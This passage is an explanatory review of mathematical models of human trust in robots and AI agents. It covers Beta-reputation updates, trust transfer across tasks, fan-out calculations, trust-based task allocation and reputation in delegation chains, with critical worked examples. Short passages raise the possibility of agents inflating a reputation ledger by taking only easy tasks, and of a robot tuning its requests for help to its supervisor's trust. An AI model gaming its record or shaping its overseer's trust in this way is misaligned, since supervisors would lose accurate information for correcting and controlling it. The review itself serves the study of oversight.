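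Suppose the supervisor starts with α = β = 2, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3. The last column of the table gives the result for the same crossings if a failure adds 1 instead.

| Stage | α | β | Expected trust | Unweighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first crossing | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| After nine safe crossings | 11 | 2 | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 | 11/13 ≈ 0.85 |
| After one failure | 11 | 5 | 11/16 ≈ 0.69 | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 |
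| After six more safe crossings | 17 | 5 | 17/22 ≈ 0.77 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| After 17 safe crossings since the failure | 28 | 5 | 28/33 ≈ 0.85 | 28/31 ≈ 0.90 |

After one failure, the supervisor needs 17 further successes to regain her earlier trust, while the unweighted count recovers after six. The robot's behavior is the same in both columns. The unweighted count is a reasonable estimate of the robot's chance of crossing safely for someone who starts from the same prior. The weighted figure predicts what this supervisor believes about that chance, so it would be a mistake to display it on a dashboard as the robot's reliability.

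The difference does not disappear with experience. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability *r*, expected trust settles at

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*_f)

With these weights, her trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time approaches 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If we read her trust as a probability, this is too low, and watching more crossings won't correct it. Guo and Yang found that *w*_f was larger than *w*ₛ for most of their participants.

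Trust can fall sharply after a failure even when the person is unbiased. If successes and failures are weighted equally, one failure after nine successes lowers trust by 0.06, while a tenth success would have raised it by only 0.01, because a failure is more informative when the record is good. The bias is the amount by which trust falls further than it would under equal weights.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission and rated their trust after every trial. The mission used four drones that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable at detecting threats. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the usual range of the model's four parameters from the other 38 people. They then chose the most probable values given that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

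The ratings also determine how narrow the Beta distribution should be. Doubling all four numbers leaves expected trust the same at every step but narrows the distribution around it. Someone whose ratings stay close to expected trust therefore gets larger values for these numbers than someone whose ratings scatter.

Guo and Yang's model had a root-mean-square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because interventions played no role in the dataset, so Guo and Yang had to remove the part of OPTIMo that learns from them. Their own model's accuracy also depended partly on the person's occasional trust ratings. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang did not test the simplest baseline, which repeats the person's last rating.

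They attribute their model's success partly to the way trust stabilises. As α and β grow, each new event changes trust less, and most participants' ratings settled similarly. In OPTIMo's performance rule, by contrast, good tracking adds the same amount every time, so the participant described above would go from a trust of 0.5 to the maximum in about four minutes if nothing else affected it.

But the model assumes that the robot does not change, so its stability is a weakness if the robot does. Suppose the supervisor has watched 900 safe crossings and 100 failures, and her expected trust is 0.75. Then a faulty software update makes the robot fail half the time. After twenty more crossings, ten of them failures, the model's estimate of her trust is still 0.73. A real supervisor would probably have lost trust in the robot well before then. ARMAV's estimate would fall sooner because it gives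 less weight to older events.

Later versions relax some of the other assumptions. In *TIP* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi replaced the all-or-nothing outcome with a score, so a drone that is right at seven of ten locations adds 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure. They fitted the model to ratings from 30 people who worked in pairs with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60% accurate. The errors were 0.085 and 0.107, and fell to 0.057 and 0.082 when the model also included what each person heard from their partner. These errors are on the same ratings used to fit the model, so they are not comparable with the 0.072 for new people. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) applies the same approach within a single task.

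### From one task to another

All the models so far represent the supervisor's trust in each robot as a single level. But she may trust a robot to cross a corridor and not to pick up a glass, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) measured how much watching a robot do one task changes people's trust in it for another, in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*.

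The study's 32 participants watched a real household robot, which fetched objects and moved around a mock flat, and a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked and handled junctions. Each person rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do three tasks. They then saw it succeed twice or fail twice at tasks of one kind, and rated all three tasks again.

Trust carried over mainly between similar tasks. In the household experiment, trust in the task that people had watched and trust in another task ended up 0.28 points apart when the tasks were of the same kind, and 1.78 points apart when they were of different kinds. Trust gained from a success also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. For the car, the gap was 1.25 points when the new task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. The data suggested that failure lowers trust more for harder tasks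 than for easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

Scores on Muir's general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks that resembled the demonstration in kind and difficulty, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of another kind.

Soh and colleagues model trust as a function that assigns each task its own value. They convert a short description of the task, such as "pick and place a lemon", into a list of 50 numbers that reflects how its words are used in English. The model learns to place the tasks in a space with fewer dimensions, where tasks that people treat alike lie close together. The similarity of two tasks at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²), which is 1 for the same task and falls towards zero as *d* increases.

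When the robot succeeds at one task, the model raises an underlying score for every task in proportion to its similarity to that one. For example, if the first successful corridor crossing raises the score for that task by 1, it raises the score for a task at distance 0.5 by about 0.78, and for one at distance 1.5 by about 0.11. The model then converts the scores into trust between 0 and 1. The scores are modeled with a Gaussian process, which uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about a whole function.

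Similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, so on its own it cannot explain why trust gained from a success transfers better to easier tasks. Soh and colleagues fix this by starting the model with a few imaginary successes and failures that represent a typical person's earlier experience. They also built two alternatives: a neural network that learns a rule for updating trust, and a hybrid that adds a neural correction to the Bayesian rule.

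The hybrid did best overall. For people not in its training data, its average error was 0.158 for the household tasks and 0.172 for driving, or about one point on the seven-point scale. A model with a single trust value, similar to OPTIMo's, had errors of 0.182 and 0.208, which is less than a quarter of a point worse. The hybrid's advantage was somewhat larger on tasks not in the training data (0.156 against 0.195 for household tasks).

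The neural correction was often large, which Soh and colleagues take as evidence that people do not update their trust purely by Bayes' rule. Removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, possibly because there was too little data for a network to learn the rule from scratch.

Measuring similarity by words has a flaw, because the task descriptions carry no information about what is physically possible. After a demonstration in which the robot avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 that the robot could go to the table and 0.61 that it could pick up a banana. The model also predicted trust of 0.83 that the robot could "navigate to the moon", a mistake no participant would have made.

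A more basic problem with the data is that participants saw only two demonstrations and lost nothing if the robot failed. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires something to be at stake. By that standard, the participants' ratings measure how competent they expected the robot to be rather than how much they trusted it. Soh and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were non-critical, and mention later experiments with bonuses, penalties and takeovers in which trust also transferred.

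### Gaze, skin and brain signals

Sensors might make it unnecessary to ask people to rate their trust. Muir and Moray found that operators monitor a machine less when they trust it, so a supervisor's eye movements should partly indicate her trust. Guo and Yang describe work by Lu and Sarter that infers trust from how long people look at one point and how far their gaze travels. Hu and colleagues classified people as trusting or distrusting using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures brain activity, and skin conductance. In *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, Alzahrani (2025) set out to combine physiological and behavioural signals with mathematical models and cultural factors.

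Guo and Yang object that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. The signals are also ambiguous. A supervisor may watch the robot's camera feed for a long time because they distrust the robot or because the corridor is dark.

Brain signals may provide information that a person's behaviour does not. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) recorded the EEG of 17 people who looked for targets from a simulated drone while an AI assistant marked each object red for a target or blue for a non-target. When a fast assistant gave the wrong colour, people answered correctly 50.2% of the time, but a classifier that used their brain signals was right 70.1% of the time. With a slower assistant, the figures were 61.1% and 75.8%. People seem to have sometimes gone along with the assistant even though their brains had registered what was really there.

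The comparison may make the classifier look better than it is, because the data kept for the fast assistant came mostly from quick responses. Baker and colleagues also did not estimate trust itself. Their result matters here because models such as OPTIMo treat behaviour as evidence of an inner state, and accepting a wrong answer by reflex is weak evidence of what a person would say she believes.

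### Differences between people

A supervisor's trust ratings depend at least as much on the supervisor as on the robot. In Xu's drone study, ratings depended strongly on who the person was and how often they intervened, and only weakly on how often the robot failed. Xu had earlier trained a model on one group of people and tested it on another. It predicted changes in trust, on a scale from −1 to 1, with an expected error of up to 0.37 in 95% of cases. He then decided to fit a separate model to each person.

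This seems to conflict with research described in *When To Seek Help* (2024), which found that the robot's characteristics influence trust the most and the person's characteristics, such as demographics, expertise and personality, influence it the least. Both findings could be right if people differ greatly in ways these categories don't capture. Soh and colleagues found only a modest association between experience with robots and higher initial trust.

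Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three types:

- *Bayesian decision makers* respond to the robot's performance and gradually settle on a level of trust.
- *Oscillators* give ratings that swing widely throughout.
- *Disbelievers* report low trust whatever the robot does. Four participants almost always gave ratings close to zero.

The first label, "Bayesian", is rather generous. Guo and Yang sorted people partly by how well the model predicted their ratings, so the label largely means that a person is predictable by this model. Someone can follow the model perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving failures three times their proper weight.

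For the other two types, the robot's record predicts trust poorly. An oscillator would have to give ratings often, which defeats the purpose of the model. A disbeliever is easy to predict, but if she has the final say, she will keep checking even a perfect robot. Guo and colleagues also found participants whose ratings fluctuated too much for the Beta model to track, though the fitted curves roughly matched the trend and most ratings fell within the model's 90% range.

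### Beyond short experiments

The evidence comes mainly from brief encounters with simulated machines. Xu's main test consisted of ten one-minute sessions, and Guo and Yang's data came from experiments of about an hour. Neither shows whether the fitted numbers would still describe the same person a month later. Xu later used OPTIMo in a real vehicle, but that trial measured how efficiently people and the vehicle worked together, not how accurate the trust estimates were.

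Several assumptions would be harder to satisfy with software agents that run on language models. Guo and Yang's model requires immediate data on whether each task succeeded, but a fault in an agent's code may go unnoticed for weeks. A word-based model of task similarity could help with the variety of tasks, but two requests can have almost the same wording and differ greatly in difficulty, as in the example of the trip to the moon.

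The models also leave out what Castelfranchi and Falcone call disposition trust, which matters a good deal for such agents. Soh and colleagues assume that the robot is not intentionally deceptive, and Xu asked participants to disregard the robot's intentions and judge only its performance, so the models estimate only competence trust.

Most of these experiments let people see how the machine performed. Soh and colleagues name partial observation as an open problem, and it arises whenever a supervisor checks only a sample. Suppose a robot makes 100 safe crossings and its supervisor watches five. Starting from α = β = 2 and adding 1 to α for each success, the Beta model predicts a trust of 102/104, or 0.98, from the robot's full log, but 7/9, or 0.78, from the crossings she saw. The second figure is the better estimate of her trust, unless she has also read the log.

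## How do trust models divide a supervisor's attention?

An estimate of the supervisor's trust helps with oversight only if it improves her choice of which robot to look at next. The simplest calculation of how many robots she can supervise uses two lengths of time and leaves out trust.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long a person can leave it unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long she then needs to bring its performance back up. Suppose the hospital supervisor attends to her robots in turn. Each robot needs her once per cycle, and a cycle lasts one neglect time plus one interaction time, so the number of robots she can handle is

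fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that runs safely for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention has a 12-minute cycle, so one supervisor can handle 12 / 2 = 6 such robots. Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's *attention demand* as the fraction of the supervisor's attention spent instructing it, which here is 2/12, or a sixth. Fan-out, the number of robots one supervisor can handle, is the inverse of attention demand.

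*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) treats fan-out as an upper bound that applies only to identical vehicles working independently. A supervisor will usually manage fewer, because the formula omits the time she needs to notice which vehicle needs attention and remember what it was doing. If that adds 30 seconds to each interaction, the interaction lasts 2.5 minutes and fan-out falls from 6 to 5.

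Neglect time is also an average, so many failures can happen sooner. Suppose a robot runs into trouble at random, once every 10 minutes on average. If the supervisor returns after 10 minutes, there is a 63% chance that trouble has already started. To reduce that chance to 10%, she would have to return after about one minute. If each visit takes 2 minutes, her fan-out would then be 1.5, which in practice means one robot.

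Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replace neglect time with *activity time*, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. They distinguish the two because a supervisor may not want to leave a robot alone even when it can carry on without a new command. For example, a hospital robot with a route to the far wing has enough instructions for eight minutes, but the supervisor may want to watch it through every busy corridor.

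Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, depends on both the robot and the interface. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses a robot's tolerance of neglect to calculate how much time its autonomy and interface leave the operator for other robots. In the example, an interface that cuts interaction time from 2 minutes to 1 raises fan-out from 6 to 11, and so does a robot that runs safely for 20 minutes instead of 10.

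### When trust sets the interval

The supervisor can also reach 11 robots without any improvement in the robots. If she trusts them enough to leave each one for 20 minutes, the formula gives 20/2 + 1 = 11, but each robot is then unattended for twice as long as its reliability safely allows.

The next table shows the average position at any moment for three levels of trust, assuming that every robot runs safely for exactly 10 minutes and then performs badly until the supervisor returns.

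| She returns to each robot after | Robots she takes on | Robots running safely | Robots overdue for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Trusting the robots more lets the supervisor add five, but it doesn't increase the number running safely. She can complete one interaction every 2 minutes, and each keeps a robot performing acceptably for 12 minutes, including the visit itself, so she can keep at most six running safely. The extra five are a waste of money if overdue robots simply stop and wait, but if they keep crossing corridors, five robots on the wards are hazards at any time.

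Undertrust also reduces the number of robots a supervisor can oversee. If she returns to each one every 4 minutes, she has time for only three, when with more trust she could have looked after six.

This way of describing the problem has a practical advantage over trust ratings, which is that both quantities are in minutes. A log of her visits gives the interval she actually leaves, and a log of faults gives the interval the robots can tolerate. The difference between them measures overreliance without anyone having to decide what a trust of 0.8 means. (Like any measure of reliance, it can't distinguish a trusting supervisor from a busy one.)

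### Short cuts for robots that gain trust

Fan-out treats all the robots alike. To divide her attention unevenly, the supervisor needs a rule for which robot comes first. One proposed rule gives a robot priority when her trust in it goes up. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017) designed such a rule in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* for robots that must visit a set of places without knowing in advance where the obstacles are.

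The robots plan their own routes cautiously. The software divides the map into cells and treats a cell as blocked if any part of it contains an obstacle, so it rules out many gaps that a robot could fit through. To find a route, it uses a model checker to test the claim that no route satisfies the requirements. A counterexample to that claim is a usable route. A person who looks through the robot's camera can mark a shorter but riskier path through a gap that the software ruled out.

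Trust then enters in this way:

1. The software estimates the person's trust in each robot with a combination of Lee and Moray's time series and OPTIMo. The estimate rises as the robot reaches goals and detects obstacles, and falls with faults and with the person's workload. Occasional trust ratings correct it.
2. Robots with higher estimated trust receive more of the goals.
3. When estimated trust in a robot rises by more than a set amount, that robot asks the person to plan a path for it. If several qualify, the one with the largest rise asks.
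4. If the robot then comes too close to an obstacle, the cautious planner takes over again, the trust estimate drops, and other robots may take on some of its goals.

The supervisor's attention therefore goes to robots that are gaining trust, whereas trust-based oversight was meant to direct it to distrusted robots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule reverses the usual arrangement. The rule makes sense if the supervisor's job is to get more out of good robots and something else keeps the bad ones safe, but it would be a poor way to find the four bad agents in a fleet of forty.

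The trigger is also a *rise* in trust rather than a high level of it. With Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, a robot requests a human-planned path if its estimated trust climbs from 0.30 to 0.36, but not if it stays at 0.90.

The safety of the scheme doesn't depend on the trust estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that the robots will eventually reach every goal, provided that (among other conditions) a clear route exists and the person always hands back control eventually. Their proof doesn't use trust, and the monitor in step 4 is responsible for preventing collisions. A mistaken estimate should therefore delay the robots but not cause a crash, as long as the sensors detect the obstacle early enough.

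In a small demonstration, three simulated robots shared seven goals while a person gave live instructions with a gamepad and mouse. One robot asked for a path, met an unknown obstacle on it, lost trust and passed a goal to another robot, which later took a shortcut successfully. Wang and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They also did not compare the run with one that ignored trust, so they could not measure any gain in time or safety.

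The estimates are also hard to interpret as trust for two reasons. First, written instructions told the person when to report a gain or loss of trust, such as a loss whenever another robot blocked the way, so the reports largely repeated events the software had already recorded. Second, estimated trust in the one robot that never needed help fell twice because the person was busy with the other two. In a longer mission, that robot could have lost goals because of such drops.

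### Jobs for the most trusted robots

The same research group later used trust to assign jobs to robots. *Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion Planning* (Liao, Wang and Zheng, 2018) simulates five robots sharing three jobs that can run in parallel. The first job is action *a*, followed by *b* and *c* in either order; the second is *d*, then *e*; and the third is *f*, with an optional *g* before it. Each robot can perform two or three of the seven actions.

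The software lists every stage the work can reach and every way of assigning the next actions to robots that can perform them. It scores each assignment by adding up the estimated trust in the robots involved, then searches for the start-to-finish plan with the highest total score. When a robot completes an action, the software can prompt the person to approve a new allocation based on the latest estimates.

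In the simulation, this led to one reallocation, when tasks *c* and *f* were still to be done. Robot 5 took *c* from robot 1 because trust in robot 5 was 0.367, compared with 0.357 for robot 1. Robot 2 took *f* from robot 3, with trust of 0.317 compared with 0.282. Both margins are narrow compared with the typical error of Guo and Yang's trust model in their own experiment, which was 0.072, or about seven times the gap between robots 5 and 1.

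Adding up trust is also a questionable way to compare plans. Suppose a delivery succeeds only if two robots both succeed, and trust in each robot is its chance of success. A plan with trusts of 0.90 and 0.50 has a total of 1.40 and a 45% chance of success, while a plan with trusts of 0.69 and 0.69 has a total of 1.38 and a chance of almost 48%. The search would choose the first plan, which is less likely to succeed. A sum also grows with every step, so unnecessary steps raise a plan's score, and the first plan in the simulation included the optional action *g*. Adding the logarithms of trust would fix both problems, because it ranks plans by the product of the trusts, which an extra step can never raise.

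The estimates are partly circular as well. Once the person approves an allocation, the model raises its trust estimates for the robots that received work and lowers them for those that could have done the work but were passed over. A robot's estimate may fall without the robot having done anything. Liao and colleagues do not report testing the model with participants or comparing it with an allocation that ignores trust.

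Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, compared four trust models with a rule that didn't use trust. They simulated search-and-rescue teams of two, five and ten humans with equal numbers of robots, and ran each team 100 times under each trust model and 100 times under the rule without trust. The humans were simulated too.

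In the smallest team, the rule that didn't use trust completed 35% of tasks, as many as the best trust models. In the mid-sized team, it completed 60%, compared with at most 63% for the trust models. In the largest team, the two best trust models completed 82%. Obi and colleagues conclude that trust generally helped in the largest team but not in the smaller ones.

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the largest team, tasks took 48.99 seconds on average under the fastest model, which Obi and colleagues designed, and 49.14 seconds under the next fastest. With a standard deviation of 9 or 10 seconds over 100 runs, chance would produce a gap at least that large most of the time. The lead of 63% over 60% is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence when several models are compared.

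The terrain also changed with team size. The small team worked on flat ground, the medium-sized team on rough ground and the large team among dense obstacles. If trust did help the largest team, the reason could be the terrain rather than its size.

### Ranking robots by what attention would change

A supervisor's attention is useful only if it changes the outcome, so even perfect estimates of each robot's reliability are not enough to decide which one she should watch. Suppose robot A fails on 5% of crossings, but so suddenly that she can prevent only a tenth of the accidents. Robot B fails on 2%, but slowly enough that she can prevent nine-tenths. Watching A would prevent 0.5 accidents per 100 crossings and watching B would prevent 1.8, so she should watch B, even though she rightly trusts it more.

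Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, rank robots on this principle but leave out trust. Their robots deliver packages through a series of waypoints. At each step a robot may move on, stay where it is or develop a fault, and only a human operator can get a faulty robot going again. The probabilities depend on whether an operator is helping. Each step adds a penalty of 2 units for a working robot or 4 for a stuck one, plus 0.75 if an operator is helping it.

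The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of robots, so finding the best allocation for the whole fleet quickly becomes infeasible. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a *restless bandit*, a problem of dividing limited attention among processes that keep changing even when they receive none. The standard shortcut is to compute a priority for each robot separately.

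A robot's *Whittle index* is the smallest extra penalty per step of an operator's time at which leaving the robot alone would be as good as helping it. The available operators go to the robots with the highest indices, and a robot with a negative index gets no help even if an operator is free.

For example, suppose three robots each have one waypoint left, with the costs above. As in the simulations, each step's costs count for 1% less than the previous step's.

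| Robot | Chance of finishing per step, alone | Chance with an operator | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0% | 50% | 197 |
| Slow | 40% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Nearly as fast alone | 60% | 70% | −0.42 |

If nobody helps the slow robot, its expected cost is 2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.6) = 4.93. A step of help costs 2.75 and leaves a 30% chance of still facing that expected cost, which adds 0.99 × 0.3 × 4.93 = 1.46. Helping therefore saves 4.93 − 2.75 − 1.46, or about 0.71, and is worthwhile at any charge below that. The stuck robot has a much higher priority because its costs never end without help.

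In simulations small enough to calculate the true optimum, with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule stayed within 13% of the optimum. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, it beat the simpler rules, including one that just sends an operator to any stuck robot. With nine robots and three operators, it took under two microseconds to make a choice, compared with about a minute for a rule that looks two steps ahead. The method fails for some fleets because they have no consistent index, but 940 of 1,000 random problems with this discount rate had one.

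These tests used identical simulated operators rather than people. The method also assumes that the software has the correct value for every probability and detects faults immediately. Software may be able to do this when a delivery robot is stuck in a pothole, but a robot that has begun to misjudge wheelchairs goes unnoticed until someone looks. If such a fault has a 1% chance of developing each minute, the chance that the robot has one is about 10% after 10 unobserved minutes and 45% after an hour. The supervisor would then have to rank robots by these probabilities, which she would estimate from their track records.

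A supervisor's own trust is a poor substitute for that record unless it is calibrated, but it predicts whether she will follow the ranking. Guo and Yang's disbelievers would presumably keep checking robots with negative indices, and a supervisor who overtrusts a robot may ignore advice to check it. If a scheduler is designed as though she follows every suggestion, it will miscalculate how much attention the fleet is getting.

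### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also help direct the supervisor's attention by asking for it, either when it is uncertain what to do or when it judges the risk to be high. Uncertainty and danger can occur separately. A robot may be unable to choose between two empty corridors that are both safe, or it may be heading for a glass door that it has confidently mistaken for an opening.

When robots request help, the supervisor doesn't have to visit those that are doing well, but the requests arrive at random and so form queues. If the same six robots each need an average of 2 minutes of help after an average of 10 minutes of work, and both times vary randomly, then in a standard queueing model about four robots are working on average, 0.8 are receiving help and 1.2 are waiting for it. The supervisor is still idle 19% of the time. When more than one robot is waiting, she again needs a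 rule for which to help first.

A system can learn such a rule from the supervisor herself. According to Dahiya and colleagues, Scaled Autonomy, a 2020 method by Swamy and others, uses recorded data to learn how an operator makes decisions and tries to replicate this. This avoids having to specify every probability and cost. But if the operator's choices reflect misplaced trust, a faithful copy will repeat her mistakes across a larger fleet.

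A trust term could also supplement requests for help by estimating how likely danger is when a robot doesn't ask. Suppose 1% of crossings are dangerous. Robot A asks for help before 90% of its dangerous crossings and 5% of its safe ones. When it doesn't ask, the chance of danger is (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.1%. Robot B asks before 20% of its dangerous crossings and 5% of its safe ones. When it doesn't ask, the chance of danger is about 0.8%, or about eight times as high.

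Both robots cross equally safely on their own, and a single trust score based on their accidents would not separate them. What differs is whether the supervisor can trust them to keep one particular contract, "ask before a dangerous crossing". She should answer requests from both, but spend her spare checks on the crossings for which B did not ask. To find out which robot is which, she has to watch some crossings without a request, because a log of requests contains none of the dangers that a robot missed. (A robot that adjusts its requests to her trust creates further problems.)

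### Where supervisors actually look

Claims that these allocation methods scale are based on simulation. Only Wang and colleagues' demonstration used a live operator, and it had three robots. The tests with larger fleets used simulated operators who always went where the software sent them.

Real operators are less orderly than these models. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studies how people divide their gaze between two robots on video. The tool tracks a person's eyes while the robots carry out separate tasks, then replays some of the moments when the person's gaze shifted and asks why. A language model suggests explanations for other shifts and drafts a summary of the person's habits, which the person reviews.

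Participants shared some patterns, but others varied between people and between scenarios. Zhou and colleagues draw on earlier research that names four influences on where a supervisor looks: how much something stands out, whether she expects anything to happen there, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort it takes. A trust model relates mainly to her expectations, so a robot that waves its arm can still distract her from the one a scheduler has prioritized.

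The study measured gaze, not trust, and did not test whether any way of directing attention catches more failures. Two robots already filled the screen with six video streams, three each, so forty robots with the same cameras would need 120.

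## Can trust be passed from one agent to another?

One supervisor cannot get to know forty robots by watching them. At thirty reviews an hour, she would need about 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts, to see each robot make fifty crossings. A fleet of 400 would take her more than eighty shifts, and some of the robots would have new software by then. But her colleagues have watched crossings she missed, and other hospitals may have used the same robots for years. If she could draw on their experience, she could form a view of a robot before seeing it move.

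Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, describe reputation as what others say about an agent's behaviour, and note that it matters most when direct experience is lacking. Most formal models of trust leave reputation out because they describe one person and one robot. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) found very little research on trust in teams with several people and several robots.

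### A model of second-hand trust

Guo and colleagues designed their 2023 model, Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP), for teams of multiple people and multiple robots. It extends their Beta model, in which expected trust is α / (α + β), where α reflects positive experience with a robot and β reflects negative experience. TIP includes both *direct* experience, which a person gets from working with the robot, and *indirect* experience, which comes from hearing about it from somebody who has worked with it.

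Direct experience adds to α and β as before, with one weight for success and another for failure. For indirect experience, suppose that person *y* tells person *x* how much *y* trusts drone A. If the report is higher than *x*'s own trust, the difference counts as good experience, and if it is lower, as bad experience:

α now = α before + *g* × (*x*'s trust in *y*) × (*y*'s report − *x*'s trust before), if the report is higher

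β now = β before + *h* × (*x*'s trust in *y*) × (*x*'s trust before − *y*'s report), if the report is lower

The gains *g* and *h* describe how strongly *x* responds to good and bad reports. Together with the starting values of α and β and the two direct weights, they make six numbers for each person and drone.

For example, suppose *x* trusts drone A at 0.5, with α = β = 2. She trusts *y* at 0.8, her gains *g* and *h* are both 5, and *y* reports a trust of 0.9 in the drone. Her α rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6, and her trust in the drone becomes 3.6/5.6, or 0.64. If *y* had reported 0.2, her β would have risen by 1.2 and her trust would have fallen to 0.38.

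Guo and colleagues assume that people express trust as a single number and report it truthfully to their teammates. They also prove that trust settles after repeated direct and indirect experience, but it may settle at the wrong level. If *x* and *y* both give failures too much weight, both will undertrust a reliable drone, and each will find that the other agrees.

TIP would be a poor rule for deciding what to believe. A report of 0.9 has the same effect whether *y* has watched ten crossings or a thousand. Each time *y* repeats the report, *x*'s trust rises again, to 0.70 and then to 0.73, even if *y* has seen nothing new. It would be better for *x* to ask for *y*'s counts and add them to her own α and β. If *y* saw 9 successes and 1 failure, her trust would be 11/14, or 0.79. With 90 successes and 10 failures, it would be 92/104, or 0.88. But Guo and colleagues meant TIP to describe how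 people respond to each other, and people may well respond to repetition.

In the TIP experiment, pairs of people searched for threats with two drones over 15 sessions of ten locations each. In each session, the computer randomly assigned one drone to each person. Afterwards, each person rated the drone they had used, shared that rating with their partner, and then rated the other drone and their partner. Including indirect experience reduced the model's typical error by about a third for the more accurate drone and by almost a quarter for the other.

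Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the full model has two more adjustable parameters than the simpler one and uses people's earlier ratings of the drone to calculate the effect of each report. Guo and colleagues fitted six parameters to the sixteen ratings that each person gave each drone. Random assignment also meant that nearly everyone soon had direct experience of both drones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the most important case for a large fleet, in which a supervisor relies only on other people's reports of how a robot behaves. Nobody had a reason to lie, either, because the bonus depended on the pair's joint performance.

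### Reputation and chains of delegation

Software agents increasingly give work to other agents, so an agent may need a reference for another agent. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent A hires a route-planning agent B, which hires a mapping agent C. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes how trust might work in such chains. It defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, whereas trust is private and depends on the task. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still not meet a particular client's requirements for a dangerous job.

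The simplest form of reputation is a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks, but an agent can inflate its score by taking only easy ones. Suppose one agent takes only easy tasks and succeeds at 99% of them. Another takes equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and succeeds at 99% of the easy ones and 85% of the hard ones, or 92% overall. The first agent gets the higher score, although the ledger has no record of it attempting a hard task.

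Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context. A credential might certify that agent B completed a given task on a given date to a given specification. These credentials resemble the contracts of Jacovi and colleagues, because a client who needs legal translation can ask for evidence about legal translation. Reputation could also reflect how an agent works, such as whether its reasoning is clear and whether it follows safety protocols.

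Authority then grows with reputation. A new agent might have a cap on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. Clients would also monitor trusted agents less. Whether a good record justifies this is a separate question. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its permissions along the whole chain.

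Permissions would shrink as a task moved down the chain. When B hires C, it could give C only the access needed for C's part of the job, so a fault in C could not expose everything A had entrusted to B. A would have no contract with C and might not be able to observe it, so B would check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A would need to trust B's ability to check. If C's work caused a loss, A would hold B liable, and B would have to recover the loss from C.

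Nobody could reasonably expect the human user to audit every subcontractor in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for new authority. But if every firebreak stopped the work, a supervisor with many chains would again face the many requests that delegation was supposed to reduce.

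The proposal contains no experiment, and Tomašev and colleagues do not work out how much authority an agent should get for a given reputation. They also leave open how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee, which they consider crucial to know.

### When second-hand trust fails

Trust is not always transitive. Even if *x* trusts *y* and *y* trusts drone A, *x* may have no reason to trust the drone, because the two kinds of trust can concern different contracts. For example, *x* might trust *y* to spot threats but not to judge machines. In the TIP experiment, people gave their partner a single trust rating, which may have reflected the partner's skill at the task as much as the quality of the partner's reports. Tomašev and colleagues note that a software agent may likewise be able to do a job without knowing enough to judge who else can do it, so they suggest that it consult an outside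 verifier before it passes the job on.

A report also becomes less informative each time it is passed on. Suppose *x* would trust an unknown robot at 0.5, and each person who relays a report does so faithfully 80% of the time and otherwise passes on something uninformative. If one person relays a rating of 0.9, *x* should trust the robot at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. After three people, the figure falls to 0.70, and after ten it is 0.54, close to the 0.5 that *x* would use without a report.

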